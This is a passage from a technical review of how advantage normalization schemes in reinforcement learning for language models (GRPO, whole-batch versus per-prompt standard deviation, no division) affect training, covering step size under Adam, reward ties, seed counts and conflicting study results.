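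The effect of a missing per-prompt baseline is clearest in search. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trains a model to add useful text to search queries and documents. It compares GRPO, normalization over the whole batch as in basic REINFORCE++, and subtracting the group mean without dividing by a standard deviation. The last worked best. Whole-batch normalization had a negligible effect, and in searches that match texts by their embeddings, the model trained with it did worse than Qwen2.5-7B without this training. Some queries are much harder than others, so under whole-batch normalization the advantages mostly reflected the difficulty of the query instead of the quality of the response, as happened with prompts A and B when they shared one mean.

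### Why right-or-wrong rewards often give ties

With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5 in groups of eight, and about 2.1 in the groups of 16 that Khatri and colleagues used. Few pairs of prompts differ enough in success rate to reach the higher limit. Graded rewards, such as the shares of votes in Li and colleagues' recommendation study, have no such limit, so the division is more likely to do harm with them.

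The length of a run matters too. Hou's runs stopped at 80 steps, and in Ge and colleagues' experiments no gap between the schemes had appeared by step 100, so the two results are compatible. Run length can't explain the tie in Khatri and colleagues' runs, which were several times as long as those in which the gap appeared.

Ge and colleagues attribute their tie at 7 billion parameters to the share of solved problems. If most groups give no learning signal, few prompts are left to reweight, and those tend to have similar success rates. The limit of 1.5 and Adam's insensitivity to a constant scale applied equally to their 1.5-billion-parameter runs, so neither can explain why only the smaller model benefited. The share of solved problems is a reasonable explanation, but the two experiments also differed in model, dataset and batch size, and the larger model's accuracy was measured on problems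 it had seen about 30 times each in training.

The schemes would perform about equally on Mistral's filtered data for a related reason, since removing the easiest and hardest problems leaves problems with similar reward standard deviations. Differences between schemes should be largest on a training set with many rarely solved problems and many that are almost always solved.

### Changes in step size during a run

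Scaling all gradients by the same constant barely changes Adam's updates, so dividing advantages by the batch standard deviation should work about as well as not dividing them. The two performed alike in *Magistral*, in Khatri and colleagues' runs and on the largely solved MATH problems. But in Ge and colleagues' runs at 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by the batch standard deviation finished 1.0 to 1.6 points ahead.

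One possible reason is that the batch standard deviation changes faster than Adam can adapt, since Adam takes roughly a thousand steps and these runs are shorter than that. If accuracy jumps from 50% to 95% halfway through a 500-step run and the gradients are otherwise equally large, dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps 2.3 times as long right after the jump and still about 25% longer at the end. Without the division, the gradient shrinks as prompts are solved, so the longer steps could speed up later training.

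A result on silent groups suggests the same conclusion. Khatri and colleagues compared averaging the loss over all prompts in a batch with averaging only over prompts whose groups were mixed. The second method had a higher performance ceiling. Silent groups contribute no gradient in either case, so the second method only makes the update larger, and this effect grows as the policy solves more prompts.

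This mechanism can't explain why dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation did better still. With mixed groups of eight, the per-prompt multiplier stays between 2 and 3, so it lengthens late steps less than the batch divisor does. Its lead over the batch divisor must come from the changed weighting or from something that neither theory covers.

The largest unexplained gap is in *SeeUPO* (2026), which trains agents on multi-turn tasks and tests them on AppWorld, where they operate simulated apps, and on a function-calling benchmark. Average scores were 60.8% with the batch divisor, 60.3% with the group divisor and 47.1% with none. Nearly all of the difference was on AppWorld, where the undivided version scored 39.9% and the others more than 62%. *SeeUPO* credits batch normalization with stabilizing training, but this mostly restates the result. Because the two divisors nearly tied,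 the weights of individual prompts can't be the cause, so it must be the size of the advantages. Adam should largely cancel that size, but it would matter if training used a separate KL penalty, gradient clipping or a learning rate that suits only one of the scales.

Differences in effective step size could also reconcile that result with Liu, Liu and colleagues' finding that removing the shared divisor helps on easy data. Hou's runs lost accuracy when the learning rate was either too high or too low. A divisor that lengthens the steps would therefore help a run whose learning rate is too low and hurt one whose rate is too high. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their experiments, so their comparison can't separate the divisor's other effects from its effect on step size.

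### What the number of seeds can settle

Many of the reported differences are too small for the number of runs behind them. On the hard GSM8K questions, the accuracy of repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A developer would need about 14 runs of each scheme for a true difference of one point to be twice its standard error, while two runs of each would be enough for a difference of three points. By this measure, Ge and colleagues' three seeds are enough to establish their larger gaps, but Hou's two seeds are too few to show whether Dr. GRPO is better.

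Ge and colleagues found that using each prompt's own standard deviation worked best, while Liu, Liu and colleagues preferred the batch's. Both trained Qwen models on GSM8K problems, with eight responses per prompt and right-or-wrong rewards. More seeds alone would not resolve the disagreement. Given the limit on reweighting, neither lead should be large, but the limit does not explain why they point in opposite directions. The tests may be part of the reason. Ge and colleagues tested mainly on questions like those in the training set, while Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged over six benchmarks that include much harder problems. Extra weight on the last unsolved questions could raise scores on questions like the training set's without raising the six-benchmark average.
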